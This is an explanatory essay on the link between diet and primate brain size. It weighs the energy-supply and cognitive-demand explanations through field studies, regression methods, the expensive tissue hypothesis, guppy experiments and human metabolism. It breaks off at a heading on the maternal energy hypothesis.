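# Energy supply or cognitive demand: two explanations of the link between diet and brain size

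## What the correlation between diet and brain size is, and why it has two readings

Among primates, species that eat mainly fruit (frugivores) tend to have larger brains for their body size than species that eat mainly leaves (folivores). Zoologists reported this pattern in 1980, and most larger analyses since then have found it again. Its cause is still disputed, and two explanations predict the same correlation. One is that fruit yields more usable energy than leaves, so a fruit diet may help meet the energy needs of a bigger brain. Brain tissue uses about twenty times as much energy as other body tissue, according to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026). The other explanation is that fruit is harder to find than leaves, so natural selection may favor bigger brains in animals that depend on it.

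### Spider monkeys and howlers

The standard illustration is a pair of monkeys that share forests in Central America. The black-handed spider monkey and the mantled howler belong to the same family, live entirely in trees and have similar body weights. *ASPM and the Evolution of Cerebral Cortical Size* (Villanea, Perry and colleagues, 2012) lists 8 kilograms for spider monkeys and 6.4 for howlers. Their brains differ far more, weighing 108 grams in spider monkeys and 52 in howlers.

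Katharine Milton, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began following howler monkeys on Barro Colorado Island in Panama in 1974 and later added the island's spider monkeys. According to her Scientific American article *Diet and Primate Evolution*, the howlers divided their feeding time about equally between young leaves and fruit for most of the year, and ate almost nothing but leaves when fruit ran short. The spider monkeys ate mainly ripe fruit. When it was scarce, they ate somewhat more leaves, but mostly they searched harder for fruit. *Gut Thinking* (Radetsky 1995), a magazine account of Milton's fieldwork, reports that fruit often made up 90 percent of their diet and stayed above half even out of season.

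The spider monkeys also ranged over a much larger area than the howlers. A howler troop on the island used about 75 acres (30 hectares). The spider monkeys used some 750 acres, and Milton told Radetsky that 2,000 might be right. The larger figure fits her 1981 paper, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*, in which she wrote that the area supplying a spider monkey's food is more than 25 times the size of a howler's.

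An energy explanation fits all this well. Milton fed caged animals food containing small plastic markers and timed their exit. The first markers emerged after about four hours in spider monkeys and twenty in howlers. A howler has a wider and longer colon, where bacteria slowly ferment leaf fibre into fatty acids that may supply up to 31 percent of its daily energy. A spider monkey eats a large volume of sugary, easily digested fruit and passes it through a smaller gut. According to this explanation, the howler has too little energy to spare to support the spider monkey's extra 56 grams of brain.

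A cognitive explanation fits the correlation equally well. Radetsky reports that the spider monkeys had to keep track of at least 100 kinds of fruit and thousands of trees, each ripening at its own time. They often visited five, ten or more fruiting trees in a day, while howlers used one or two large ones. Milton proposed that selection had favoured the larger brain because it helped the animal keep up a diet of ripe fruit.

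Comparing howlers and spider monkeys doesn't show which explanation is right, and the monkeys differ in more than diet. Howlers travel as one troop, while spider monkeys split up by day into small, changing parties and gather again at dusk. Young howlers are on their own after 12 to 14 months, but young spider monkeys stay close to their mothers for three years or more. Researchers have linked both social life and the length of childhood to brain size.

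Fossil evidence also complicates the comparison between howlers and spider monkeys. In *Relative Brain Size, Gut Size, and Evolution in New World Monkeys*, Hartwig, Rosenberger and colleagues (2011) point to *Protopithecus*, an extinct Brazilian relative of the howlers that apparently ate fruit but had a small brain compared with the spider monkey's branch of the family. If they are right, the howler's ancestors had small brains before they started eating leaves. Hartwig and colleagues suggest that the enlarged throat and face that go with howling may have left less room for the braincase. Comparing two species captures only one evolutionary split, so any difference between them could be mistaken for the cause of the difference in brain size.

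### Measuring brain size across many species

Large animals have large brains, so a comparison across species must first take out body size. Researchers plot the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass and fit a straight line:

$$\log(\text{brain mass}) = a + b \times \log(\text{body mass}) + \text{residual}$$

The line gives the brain mass expected at each body mass. A species' residual is its distance above or below the line, and it measures relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller the species' brain is than expected for its body mass.

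Harry Jerison, who compiled brain sizes across the animal kingdom, used a line for mammals in general with *b* = 2/3 and, for masses in grams and base-ten logarithms, *a* = −0.92. This gives an expected brain mass of 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3). For a spider monkey of 8,000 grams, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 400 = 48 grams. The actual brain weighs 108 grams, which is 2.25 times the expected mass, a residual of 0.35. For a howler of 6,400 grams, the expected brain mass is 41.4 grams and the actual mass is 52 grams, which is 1.26 times as much, a residual of 0.10. Body size therefore explains only a little of the difference in brain size, and after correcting for it, the spider monkey still has about 80 percent more brain than the howler. Hartwig and colleagues, who used individual animals with known body and brain measurements, obtained ratios of about 2.2 and 1.4, which puts the excess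 nearer to 60 percent.

A species' residual also depends on which other species are used to fit the line. The howler is above Jerison's line for all mammals, but most howlers fall well below the line that Hartwig and colleagues fitted to New World monkeys alone.

Shared ancestry creates a further difficulty. The colobine monkeys of Africa and Asia have compartmented stomachs, much like a cow's, in which bacteria break down leaves. If twenty colobine species inherited this stomach and a smallish brain from one ancestor, an ordinary regression would count them as twenty independent cases of leaf-eaters with small brains, rather than one. This would make the result look much more certain than it is.

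Phylogenetic regression corrects for this. It adds the diet term to the equation and changes the assumption about the errors:

$$\log(\text{brain}_i) = a + b\,\log(\text{body}_i) + c\,\text{Fruit}_i + e_i, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j) = \lambda\,\sigma^2\,t_{ij}$$

Here Fruit is 1 for a frugivore and 0 for a folivore, and *t* is the length of evolutionary history that species *i* and *j* shared before their lineages split. Close relatives have a large *t*, so the method assumes that they tend to deviate from the regression line in the same direction and gives them less weight as separate evidence. The value of λ is estimated from the data. When λ is zero, shared ancestry has no effect and the method reduces to ordinary regression. When λ is one, relatives resemble each other as much as they would if brain size had drifted at random along the branches of the family tree. Powell, Isler and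 Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, found λ close to one in every primate model they fitted, so an analysis that ignores ancestry can mislead. They also kept body mass in the equation, as above, rather than computing residuals first and then regressing them on diet, an older practice that gives biased estimates.

Ecology explained little of the variation in brain size beyond what body mass already explained. Body mass alone accounted for 77 percent of the variation in one of the two datasets and 73 percent in the other. Adding diet, home range, group size, activity by day or night, and life on the ground or in trees raised those figures to 80 and 75 percent.

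### From 1980 to 2017

The zoologists Clutton-Brock and Harvey (1980), in *Primates, brains and ecology*, lacked these methods, but they made some comparisons within primate families, which partly controls for shared ancestry. Within families, folivores had comparatively smaller brains than frugivores. Brain size also increased with home range size. According to Deaner et al. (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, researchers interpreted these results by treating fruit-eating and large ranges as stand-ins for the mental work of mapping food in space and time. Milton (1981), in *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods*, argued for that interpretation from the two monkey species she studied.

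In 1992 Robin Dunbar showed that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain and handles much of perception and reasoning. Dunbar's plot of relative neocortex size against the share of fruit in the diet showed no relationship. For the next two decades, the usual explanation was the social brain hypothesis, which claims that the demands of group life selected for larger brains.

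Alex DeCasien, a doctoral student at New York University, came to the subject because two studies contradicted each other, as she describes in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. One found the largest brains in monogamous primates, and the other found them in species where several males and several females mate with one another. Both research teams claimed that their results supported the social brain hypothesis. The studies had used different species, and far more brain measurements had become available since.

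*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) covered more than 140 primate species, excluding humans as an outlier. Earlier studies had covered at most 43. DeCasien and colleagues sorted the species into folivores, frugivores, mixed eaters of fruit and leaves, and omnivores, which also eat animal protein. They tested diet, group size, social system and mating system as predictors of brain size, controlling for body size and ancestry. Frugivores and mixed feeders had significantly larger brains than folivores, as did omnivores by a smaller margin. None of the social measures predicted brain size.

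KPBS's *What Gave Some Primates Bigger Brains?* (2017) reported that frugivores had about 25 percent more brain tissue than folivores of the same body size, which is a *c* of roughly 0.1 in the equation above. Spider monkeys and howlers differ by much more, 60 to 80 percent, so the textbook pair is an extreme case of the general pattern. Later reanalyses have contested both parts of the finding, that diet predicts brain size and that social life does not. Powell and colleagues found that brain size correlated more consistently with home range than with diet, and *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) found that social life also had an effect.

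### One result, two readings

DeCasien and colleagues did not claim to know why the correlation exists. Their abstract ends with a range of possible explanations, including spatial memory, the extraction of food from shells and skins, and "overcoming metabolic constraints". The last is a different kind of explanation because it concerns how an animal meets a brain's energy needs and leaves open what the brain is for. The university's press release, *Why are primates big-brained?* (2017), left out this range and presented the results as "evidence of the cognitive demands" of getting certain foods.

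Outside commentators are divided in the same way. Stephen Montgomery, who studies brain evolution at Cambridge, told KPBS that diet might be an exception among the many candidate factors because it is directly related to energy. Robert Barton, who worked with Powell on the competing analysis, said in Scientific American's *Food for Thought* that he would not be tempted to speculate about a role for specific nutrients. Dunbar told Smithsonian Magazine that the study had a serious structural flaw, because diet is a constraint on brain size while sociality is a cause, so the two cannot be treated as rival explanations in one regression.

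Dunbar's objection rests on the distinction between an enabling condition and a selection pressure, which holds whether or not he is right about sociality. An enabling condition makes a trait possible or easier to sustain without itself favouring it. A selection pressure makes individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Fruit could be an enabling condition for larger brains, a selection pressure for them, or both. *Diet drove brain and dental morphological coevolution in strepsirrhine primates*, a study of the primate branch that includes lemurs and lorises, records both interpretations in the literature and calls the enabling kind an "unconstraint".

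In the energy explanation, a population shifts towards fruit and takes in more usable energy each day. Individuals with slightly larger brains already had some advantage unrelated to fruit, perhaps in dealing with rivals or predators, but the extra food their brains required had cancelled it. The richer diet makes that requirement easier to meet, so larger-brained individuals now benefit overall, and the average brain grows over many generations.

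The cognitive-demand explanation starts from the same shift in diet. Fruit is scattered, stays ripe only briefly and often has a tough skin. Individuals that remember and plan better find more of it and raise more young. Larger brains spread because they help animals get fruit, and the extra fruit supplies the energy those brains need.

Both explanations must account for the burden of a larger brain as well as its benefit. Milton wrote that selection would not have favoured an organ that uses so much energy unless the animals gained a pronounced benefit from it. DeCasien made the same point about her own result, saying that a better diet allows a larger brain but "it still doesn't explain why it would be advantageous". Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, agree that lifting a constraint is necessary for brain growth but not sufficient.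 The disagreement is over whether the burden or the benefit differs between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters. Brain size should settle near the point where the burden of one more gram, measured in surviving offspring, equals its benefit. More readily available energy reduces the burden of that gram, and harder foraging increases its benefit. Either change makes *c* positive, so a regression on diet cannot show which one occurred.

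The two explanations are even harder to separate in tropical forests, where, as Milton notes, the best foods tend to be the scarcest. A label such as "frugivore" therefore indicates both a better energy supply and a harder search for food, and a larger sample of species labelled in the same way does not separate the two.

Omnivores partly help to distinguish the two explanations. Animal protein is rich food, yet in the 2017 data omnivores had significantly smaller brains than frugivores. DeCasien suggested to KPBS that many of these omnivores eat insects, which may be abundant and easy to catch. That would favour the cognitive-demand explanation, because a rich diet that is easy to get would go with a smaller brain. But she offered the idea after seeing the result, and the study did not measure how hard each food was to get.

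### The reverse chain

The correlation could also arise because bigger brains changed what animals ate. Suppose brains grew for a reason unrelated to food, such as life in larger groups. Animals with bigger brains could then find and open foods they couldn't get before, and would eat more fruit as a result. Dunbar and Shultz lean towards this explanation, suggesting that foraging skill may be a way to feed a large brain that the animal needs for some other purpose.

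The forward and reverse chains can also form a loop. In IBTimes UK's *What primates eat predicts how big their brains will be*, DeCasien described one in which a better diet lifted the limit on brain size and a larger brain then helped primates find better food. Milton had given Radetsky much the same account in 1995. Dunbar mocked the idea as a claim that better diets drove large brains so as to allow better diets. This is a little unfair, because the loop isn't circular if a small gain in diet in one generation can support a small gain in brain size in a later one. But a loop does make it harder to tell which came first, because living species show only the result so far.

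Statistical analysis has so far been of limited help in showing whether diet drives brain size or the reverse. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, used path analysis, which links several regressions into a diagram of arrows, and treated each variable in turn as the outcome. The arrows pointed both ways, since fruit-eating helped to predict overall brain size, and parts of the brain also helped to predict fruit-eating. When they split the brain in two, a larger neocortex went with less fruit, while a larger volume in the rest of the brain went with more. Powell and colleagues had already objected that path analysis arranges regression coefficients according to a causal story that the researcher supplies, and cannot discover that story from correlations. They accepted Dunbar and Shultz's principle that comparative work should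 separate selection pressures from constraints, but added that it remained unclear how to do so in practice.

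## The view that better food frees energy for a larger brain

### What a brain costs to run

An adult human's brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) attributes this mainly to electrical signalling. The largest share of the energy goes to passing signals across synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. An animal can save little energy by resting its brain, because the brain's energy use varies only slightly between activities (Isler and van Schaik, 2014, *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*).

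The supply also has to be continuous, since even a temporary interruption can damage the brain. A starving animal can turn its fat into ketones, an alternative fuel, but ketones cover only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's needs. The young are more vulnerable than adults because their brains use a larger share of their energy, over 60 percent of resting energy in a newborn human.

A brain's weight is only a rough guide to how much energy it uses. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, argues that the number of neurons determines a brain's energy use, because a neuron uses about the same amount in every species. A human brain has about ten times as many neurons as a rodent brain of the same size would have. If this is right, a gram of primate brain uses much more energy than a gram of rodent brain.

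Leslie Aiello, then an anthropologist at University College London, saw two problems with the idea that large-brained animals eat richer food because they need more fuel. First, richer food brings in more energy only if the animal eats as much of it as before, and human hunter-gatherers eat less food per day than smaller-brained primates on poorer diets. The second problem concerned basal metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses at complete rest. In the data available when Aiello (1997) wrote *Brains and guts in human evolution*, mammals with relatively large brains did not have higher basal metabolic rates, and humans had about the rate expected of any mammal their size. A body that uses more energy for its brain but no more in total must use less for something else.

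### Aiello and Wheeler's energy budget

In 1995 Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed, in their expensive tissue hypothesis, that a better diet allowed a smaller gut and that the energy saved fueled a larger brain.

They worked this out for a 65-kilogram man with a basal metabolic rate of 90.6 watts, or about 1,870 kilocalories a day. Five organs, the brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut, make up just under 7 percent of his mass and account for nearly 70 percent of that energy. Aiello and Wheeler compared the mass of each organ with the mass expected in a primate of his size. For the brain and gut they fitted lines to data from monkeys and apes, with body mass in kilograms:

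$$\log_{10}(\text{brain in grams}) = 0.72 \times \log_{10}(65) + 1.35 = 2.655$$

$$\log_{10}(\text{gut in kilograms}) = 0.853 \times \log_{10}(65) - 1.271 = 0.275$$

These give an expected brain mass of about 450 grams and an expected gut mass of 1.88 kilograms. The man's actual brain weighs 1.3 kilograms and his gut weighs 1.1 kilograms. The table below combines Aiello's figures for energy use per kilogram with the expected masses that Mann (2002) lists in *Evolutionary implications for human brain development and fatty acid intake*.

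| Organ | Actual mass (kg) | Expected mass (kg) | Energy use (watts per kg) | Difference in cost (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.30 | 0.45 | 11.2 | +9.5 |
| Gut | 1.10 | 1.88 | 12.2 | −9.5 |
| Liver | 1.40 | 1.56 | 12.2 | −2.0 |
| Kidneys | 0.30 | 0.24 | 23.3 | +1.4 |
| Heart | 0.30 | 0.32 | 32.3 | −0.6 |

The extra 0.85 kilograms of brain use 9.5 watts, or about 200 kilocalories a day, at 11.2 watts per kilogram. The missing 0.78 kilograms of gut would have used the same amount, at 12.2 watts per kilogram. The differences in energy use among the other three organs nearly cancel out.

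Aiello argued that no organ other than the gut could have shrunk enough to free the energy for a larger brain. The heart has to pump blood, the kidneys have to concentrate urine, and the liver has to store the glucose that the brain runs on. Muscle uses only 0.5 watts per kilogram, so to free that energy a man would have to replace 19 kilograms of it, or 70 percent of the total, with tissue that used no energy at all.

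The balance depends heavily on how much energy gut tissue is assumed to use. Aiello and Wheeler used the same figure for the gut and the liver, 12.2 watts per kilogram. If gut tissue used half as much, the smaller gut would save less than 5 watts, about half of what the extra brain tissue needs. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe only one species.

Leaves require a larger gut than ripe fruit, oily seeds or meat, and on this view diet affects brain size only through the gut. Aiello and Wheeler found that among 18 species of monkeys and apes, those with relatively large guts had relatively small brains, with a correlation of −0.69. The siamang, a large gibbon that spends more time eating leaves than fruit, has a relatively larger gut and smaller brain than the lar gibbon, which eats more fruit. But the analysis did not account for shared ancestry, and several of the species were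 closely related colobine monkeys, so the number of independent cases was well below 18.

### Looking for the trade-off in other mammals

Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler, at the University of Zurich, published a much larger test in 2011. Navarrete spent more than two years dissecting animals, because vets and pathologists usually discard the organs she needed. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports a total of 191 specimens from 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. Navarrete weighed the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys, spleen, stomach and intestines, and excluded fat when measuring body size so that a fat animal would not seem to have small organs.

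Across the 100 species, relative brain size was unrelated to the relative size of the gut or of any other expensive organ. According to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?*, brain size among the 23 primate species rose with gut size, the opposite of what Aiello and Wheeler had found. Isler cautioned that some small-brained primates, such as lemurs, store fat in unusual places like the tail, so the team may have overestimated these animals' lean body size and missed a real relationship.

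Aiello and Wheeler replied that they had meant to explain humans and had never offered a rule for all mammals. In their 1995 paper, they had acknowledged that other species might meet the energy needs of a larger brain in other ways. The reply works for mammals in general but less well for primates, because in a 1997 article Aiello extended the trade-off to non-human primates and claimed that animals with poor diets and large guts cannot also have relatively large brains. The larger dataset did not support that claim, which is the one relevant to fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters.

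Herculano-Houzel's argument about neurons may be a reason for caution about the findings of Navarrete's team, which compared brains by size across mammals. If a gram of brain uses more energy in a monkey than in a rodent, size is a poor measure of how much energy each species's brain needs. This could obscure a real trade-off across mammals, but it is a much weaker explanation for the result within primates, where brain size and neuron number rise together.

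Navarrete found one trade-off, between brain size and body fat. Species with larger brains carried less fat, and the effect was strongest in wild animals and in females. Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, took this to be the typical trade-off in mammals. But having less fat can't free the energy for a larger brain in the way that Aiello and Wheeler thought a smaller gut did. Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, reported that a kilogram of fat uses about 4.5 kilocalories a day and a kilogram of brain about 240. Losing a kilogram of fat would therefore free enough resting energy for only 19 grams of brain. The Zurich team explained the trade-off by proposing that fat reserves and clever foraging are alternative ways of surviving a food shortage, and that fat is heavy to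 carry. The correlation was absent among the primates, many of which had lived in captivity, where animals are often over- or underweight. Isler and van Schaik later wrote that the result was a by-product of their test and needed checking in an independent sample.

Heldstab and colleagues list support for the gut trade-off in cold-blooded animals (guppies, cichlid fishes, and frogs and toads), but little or none in warm-blooded ones (birds, bats, primates and mammals in general).

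### Guppies bred for brain size

Comparisons between species cannot show whether growing a larger brain makes the gut shrink. Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues in Sweden tested this by breeding Trinidadian guppies, starting with three separate populations of 75 pairs each. Since they could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, they let each pair produce at least two broods first. They then measured how far each parent's brain was above or below the weight expected for its body length, and added the two figures for each pair. In each population, offspring of the highest-scoring pairs founded a large-brained line and offspring of the lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained one, giving six lines in all.

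After two generations, brains were 9 percent heavier in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by 8 percent in females and 20 percent in males, and they had fewer offspring. Adult body size was the same in both groups, and all the fish ate the same flake food and brine shrimp.

The larger brains seem to have been useful. In a learning test, the team fed females next to a card with either two or four symbols on it, then put up the cards without food and recorded which one each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose the correct card more often. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that large-brained fish might prefer four symbols to two. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, answered that all the fish had eaten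 and got no other food during the experiment, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference. Large-brained males also learned a maze faster when a female was waiting at the end, as Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* found no effect of brain size on how seventh-generation females learned when the rewarded choice kept switching.

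In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) tested whether guppies with larger brains and smaller guts meet their energy needs by eating more or by extracting more energy from their food. They counted the food pellets eaten and measured the energy left in the droppings, and found no significant difference between large- and small-brained fish in either. But the large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, though they had caught up by the age of two. Because a guppy's survival depends on its size, that delay could reduce its chance of surviving.

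Large-brained females ate 25 percent more pellets on average than small-brained females (46.7 versus 37.4), but the measurements were too variable to rule out chance. The digestion figures came from only 12 pooled samples. So large-brained guppies may well have compensated to some extent without the experiment detecting it.

Still, this is the best evidence that brain and gut can compete for energy, because the experimenters changed brain size and gut size changed as a result. Diet did not differ between the lines, so the experiment did not test whether better food, such as fruit instead of leaves, leads to a larger brain. Isler and van Schaik add that large, long-lived social animals may respond differently from small fish that breed quickly.

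Because researchers cannot breed humans for brain size, Shirley Bezerra and colleagues looked for competition between tissues by scanning 70 young women of South Asian ancestry in London. They treated investment in brain tissue and in lean body tissue as latent variables, which are quantities that researchers cannot measure directly but can estimate from several related measurements. They estimated brain investment from the volumes of the cerebrum, cerebellum and skull cavity, and lean-tissue investment from muscle mass and the combined volume of the heart, liver, kidneys and spleen. They then used a statistical method designed to estimate the effect of brain investment on lean-tissue investment even when a third factor influences both.

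The estimated effect on lean tissue was −0.41, in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, which includes zero. For fat the estimate was −0.56, with an interval from −2.46 to 2.28. A more conventional analysis gave a small positive effect on lean tissue. The women were mostly students with plenty to eat, so competition for energy might not show in them. The team also could not measure the gut, because it moves too much during a scan. The study therefore does little to strengthen or weaken the original hypothesis.

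### Other ways to pay

Isler and van Schaik had by then put forward a broader claim, which they call the expensive brain framework and others call the expensive brain hypothesis. A larger brain must be paid for by more energy intake or by less spending on any other function. One can write it as a budget, where each Δ is the change from a smaller-brained ancestor:

$$\Delta E_{\text{brain}} = \Delta E_{\text{intake}} - \Delta E_{\text{gut}} - \Delta E_{\text{other organs}} - \Delta E_{\text{movement}} - \Delta E_{\text{growth and offspring}}$$

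Aiello and Wheeler's hypothesis is the special case in which energy intake stays the same and a smaller gut frees all the extra energy the larger brain needs. If the gut does not shrink, another part of the energy budget has to change instead, so Navarrete's result did not rule out the broader hypothesis.

The evidence that higher energy intake supports larger brains has improved since 1995. With more data and a correction for shared ancestry, Isler and van Schaik found that placental mammals with larger brains for their size do have higher basal metabolic rates. Among primates, differences in basal metabolic rate account for up to 35 percent of the variation in relative brain size. In a sample of 29 primate species, those with better diets also had higher basal metabolic rates. These findings remove much of the puzzle that the expensive tissue hypothesis set out to solve, and they support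 the simpler idea again that richer food supplies more energy. Isler and van Schaik acknowledge that this doesn't show that better food came before larger brains.

Different groups of animals cut different uses of energy to support a larger brain. In a sample of 194 bird species, those with larger brains had smaller flight muscles, and migratory birds have smaller brains than sedentary ones. Among mammals that bear single, well-developed young, such as monkeys, larger-brained species grow more slowly. Among mammals that bear litters of helpless young, larger-brained species have smaller litters. Isler and van Schaik had predicted this difference between the two groups of mammals, which makes it better evidence than a correlation noticed afterwards.

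A hypothesis this broad is hard to refute, though, because energy is conserved. Every animal with a larger brain must get the energy for it somehow, whatever caused the brain to grow. The hypothesis can fail only where it predicts how a particular group will supply that energy. Researchers have tested many possible trade-offs, and some results have been negative. Heldstab and colleagues report that large testes trade off against brain size in bats but not in other mammals, and that the evidence for a trade-off with the immune system is mixed. Testing enough organs will also turn up a few that correlate with brain size by chance.

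When Isler and van Schaik tested their framework on primates, diet quality and maximum lifespan together explained about 43 percent of the variation in relative brain size. A model with lifespan, newborn weight and the stability of the diet over the year explained 79 percent. In Powell and colleagues' models, ecology explained at most about 13 percent of the variation that body mass left unexplained. Much of the gap comes from the choice of variables. Lifespan and newborn weight are not features of the food supply, and a larger brain could itself lengthen life. The 79 percent also comes from a regression on residuals that did not account for ancestry, although Isler and van Schaik report that the same variables remained significant when they did account for it.

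### How humans came by the energy

Humans seem to have increased their energy intake. In 2016, Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured daily energy use in 141 people and 56 great apes. After adjusting for body size, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans, according to The Scientist's *Study: Faster Metabolism Boosted Human Brains*. Much of the difference was in basal metabolic rate. *The aorta in humans and African great apes, and cardiac output* (2023) adds some anatomical support. Relative to body mass, the base of the aorta is wider in humans than in gorillas or chimpanzees, as one would expect if the human heart delivers more blood to a body that uses more energy.

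The extra brain tissue in Aiello and Wheeler's calculation needs about 200 kilocalories a day. An additional 400 would cover that twice over, without any saving from a smaller gut. Aiello welcomed the result and told Science that it showed "for the first time that we do have a higher metabolic rate". The smaller gut may still have saved energy, since humans have other energy needs that apes lack. They have babies more often than their size and long childhoods would suggest, and they carry more fat. But the result refutes the argument that humans must have used less energy elsewhere because their total use had not risen.

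The fossils are compatible with both ways of supplying a larger brain with energy. *Homo ergaster*, an early member of the human genus, appeared a little under two million years ago with a braincase of just over 800 cubic centimetres, about 70 percent larger than the average for the australopithecines that preceded it. Aiello noted that it also had a barrel-shaped chest and a narrower pelvis, which would have left less room for a gut. Because guts do not fossilise, their size has to be inferred from the skeleton, and much of this inference rests on one specimen from Kenya.

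Researchers also disagree about where the additional energy came from. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argued that a raw diet could not have supplied it. In their model, the energy a body needs rises with body mass to the power 0.75, while the energy a primate gathers per hour rises only with mass to the power 0.526. Feeding time must therefore rise with mass to the power 0.224, so a species twice as heavy must feed about 17 percent longer each day, even without a larger brain. Because feeding hours are limited, a great ape on raw food could support a large body or a great many neurons, but not both. They suggested that human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking.

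Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, disagreed. The exponent 0.526 came from ten species of non-human primates that ate mostly plants, and they saw no reason to apply it to ancestors who ate meat. They replaced it with a fixed number of kilocalories per hour of foraging, *Q*. With *H* for hours, *M* for mass in kilograms and *N* for neurons in billions, their equation is

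$$H \times Q = 103 \times (M_{\text{body}} - M_{\text{brain}})^{0.75} + 6N$$

A 70-kilogram human with 100 billion neurons needs about 3,050 kilocalories a day, of which the neurons use 600. The figure for the neurons is about twice Aiello and Wheeler's figure for the brain, so using it does not make a large brain look easier to feed. Meeting the daily total would take about six hours of foraging at 500 kilocalories an hour, or twelve at 250. The rest of the body also needs a lot of energy. According to the equation, a gorilla that slimmed from 110 to 100 kilograms could go from 33 billion neurons to 60 billion on the same amount of food.

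This shows that energy gained per hour matters a great deal, but not that early humans reached 500 kilocalories an hour without cooking. Cornélio and colleagues assumed that figure, and cooking is one way foragers might have reached it. The oldest site they rated as strong evidence of human control of fire is Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, from about 790,000 years ago. *Homo ergaster* already had its larger brain a million years earlier. Ashes and burnt bones are easily lost over such long periods, so earlier cooking remains possible, but crediting it with the first large expansion of the brain requires assuming that there were fires that left no clear trace.

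They also fed mice raw or cooked beef for four days, using a method from earlier research that supported the cooking hypothesis, and found that cooking did not increase the energy the mice got from the meat. They did not test starchy roots, which cooking might have improved. National Geographic raised a related doubt about the 2012 model, suggesting that a switch from leaves to animal protein and fat might explain the human brain without cooking. Richard Wrangham, the anthropologist best known for the cooking hypothesis, disagreed but accepted that someone needed to measure how quickly primates digest raw animal food.

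Both sides of this dispute accept that meat, cooked food and better foraging would each increase the energy gained per hour, and that any of them would make it easier to supply a large brain with energy. For the link between diet and brain size, this agreement matters more than which side is right.

### What an animal does with spare energy

Extra food can supply the energy for a larger brain without making that brain advantageous, because the animal could also use the energy to grow faster, store fat or raise more young. If an animal has 100 kilocalories a day left for raising young, and a slightly larger brain would use 10 of them, the animal would raise a tenth fewer young each year. Selection would then favour the larger brain only if it lengthened the animal's reproductive life by more than 11 percent. If a richer diet doubled the surplus to 200 kilocalories, the same brain would reduce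 the number of young by a twentieth, and lengthening reproductive life by just over 5 percent would be enough.

A larger brain that adds 8 percent to reproductive life would therefore spread on the rich diet but not on the poor one. This is the strongest case for the energy view, because the brain's benefit is the same on both diets and only the food differs. But a larger brain that adds nothing to reproductive life would spread on neither diet, and all of the extra 100 kilocalories would go into producing young.

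Animals sometimes spend surplus energy on reproduction rather than on a larger brain. Isler and van Schaik found that in non-human primates whose group members help mothers with their infants, the energy saved went into more frequent births, and brains were if anything smaller than in species without helpers. In the guppy experiment, larger brains evolved because the experimenters chose the parents, even though larger-brained fish had fewer offspring. In the wild, the benefits of a larger brain would have had to make up for that loss. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* (2022) makes the same point about the expensive tissue hypothesis, that the drawbacks of a larger brain are justified only where selection for cognitive ability is strong enough.

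Aiello accepted from the start that a better diet only enabled brain growth. She called it a "prime releaser" and looked elsewhere for the selection pressures, which she called "prime movers". Her candidates included larger groups and upright walking, which freed the arms and hands for faster, better coordinated movements that needed more neural circuitry. She also allowed that difficult foraging might be a prime mover, in which case diet would have both supplied energy for a larger brain and selected for one.

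Isler and van Schaik make the bolder argument that most animals would benefit from being cleverer, whether in finding food, avoiding predators or dealing with rivals. If that benefit is nearly universal, it cannot explain why some species have larger brains than others, and the differences must come mainly from how much energy each species can supply to its brain. They give the example of lemurs, many of which live in groups and seem to face much the same social problems as monkeys, yet have smaller brains.

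The argument holds only if the benefit is similar across species as well as widespread, and nobody has measured whether it is similar. If remembering where food is helps a spider monkey more than a howler, the two species differ in benefit as well as in energy cost, and the energy view explains only part of the difference between their brains. Heldstab and colleagues bring the two views closer still by arguing that cognition usually drives brain growth only where it improves an animal's energy balance. Cognition does this most directly by helping the animal find more food.

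## The view that parents' energy limits brain growth

An animal's brain does most of its growing before the animal can feed itself. In mammals, the mother supplies the energy for this growth, first through the placenta and then in milk. In 1981 the anthropologist Robert Martin used this to explain differences in brain size between species. According to his maternal energy hypothesis, the energy a mother can supply during development limits her offspring's brain size. If so, a monkey's brain size depends less on its own diet than on its mother's diet while the monkey was developing.

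### From the mother's diet to the offspring's brain

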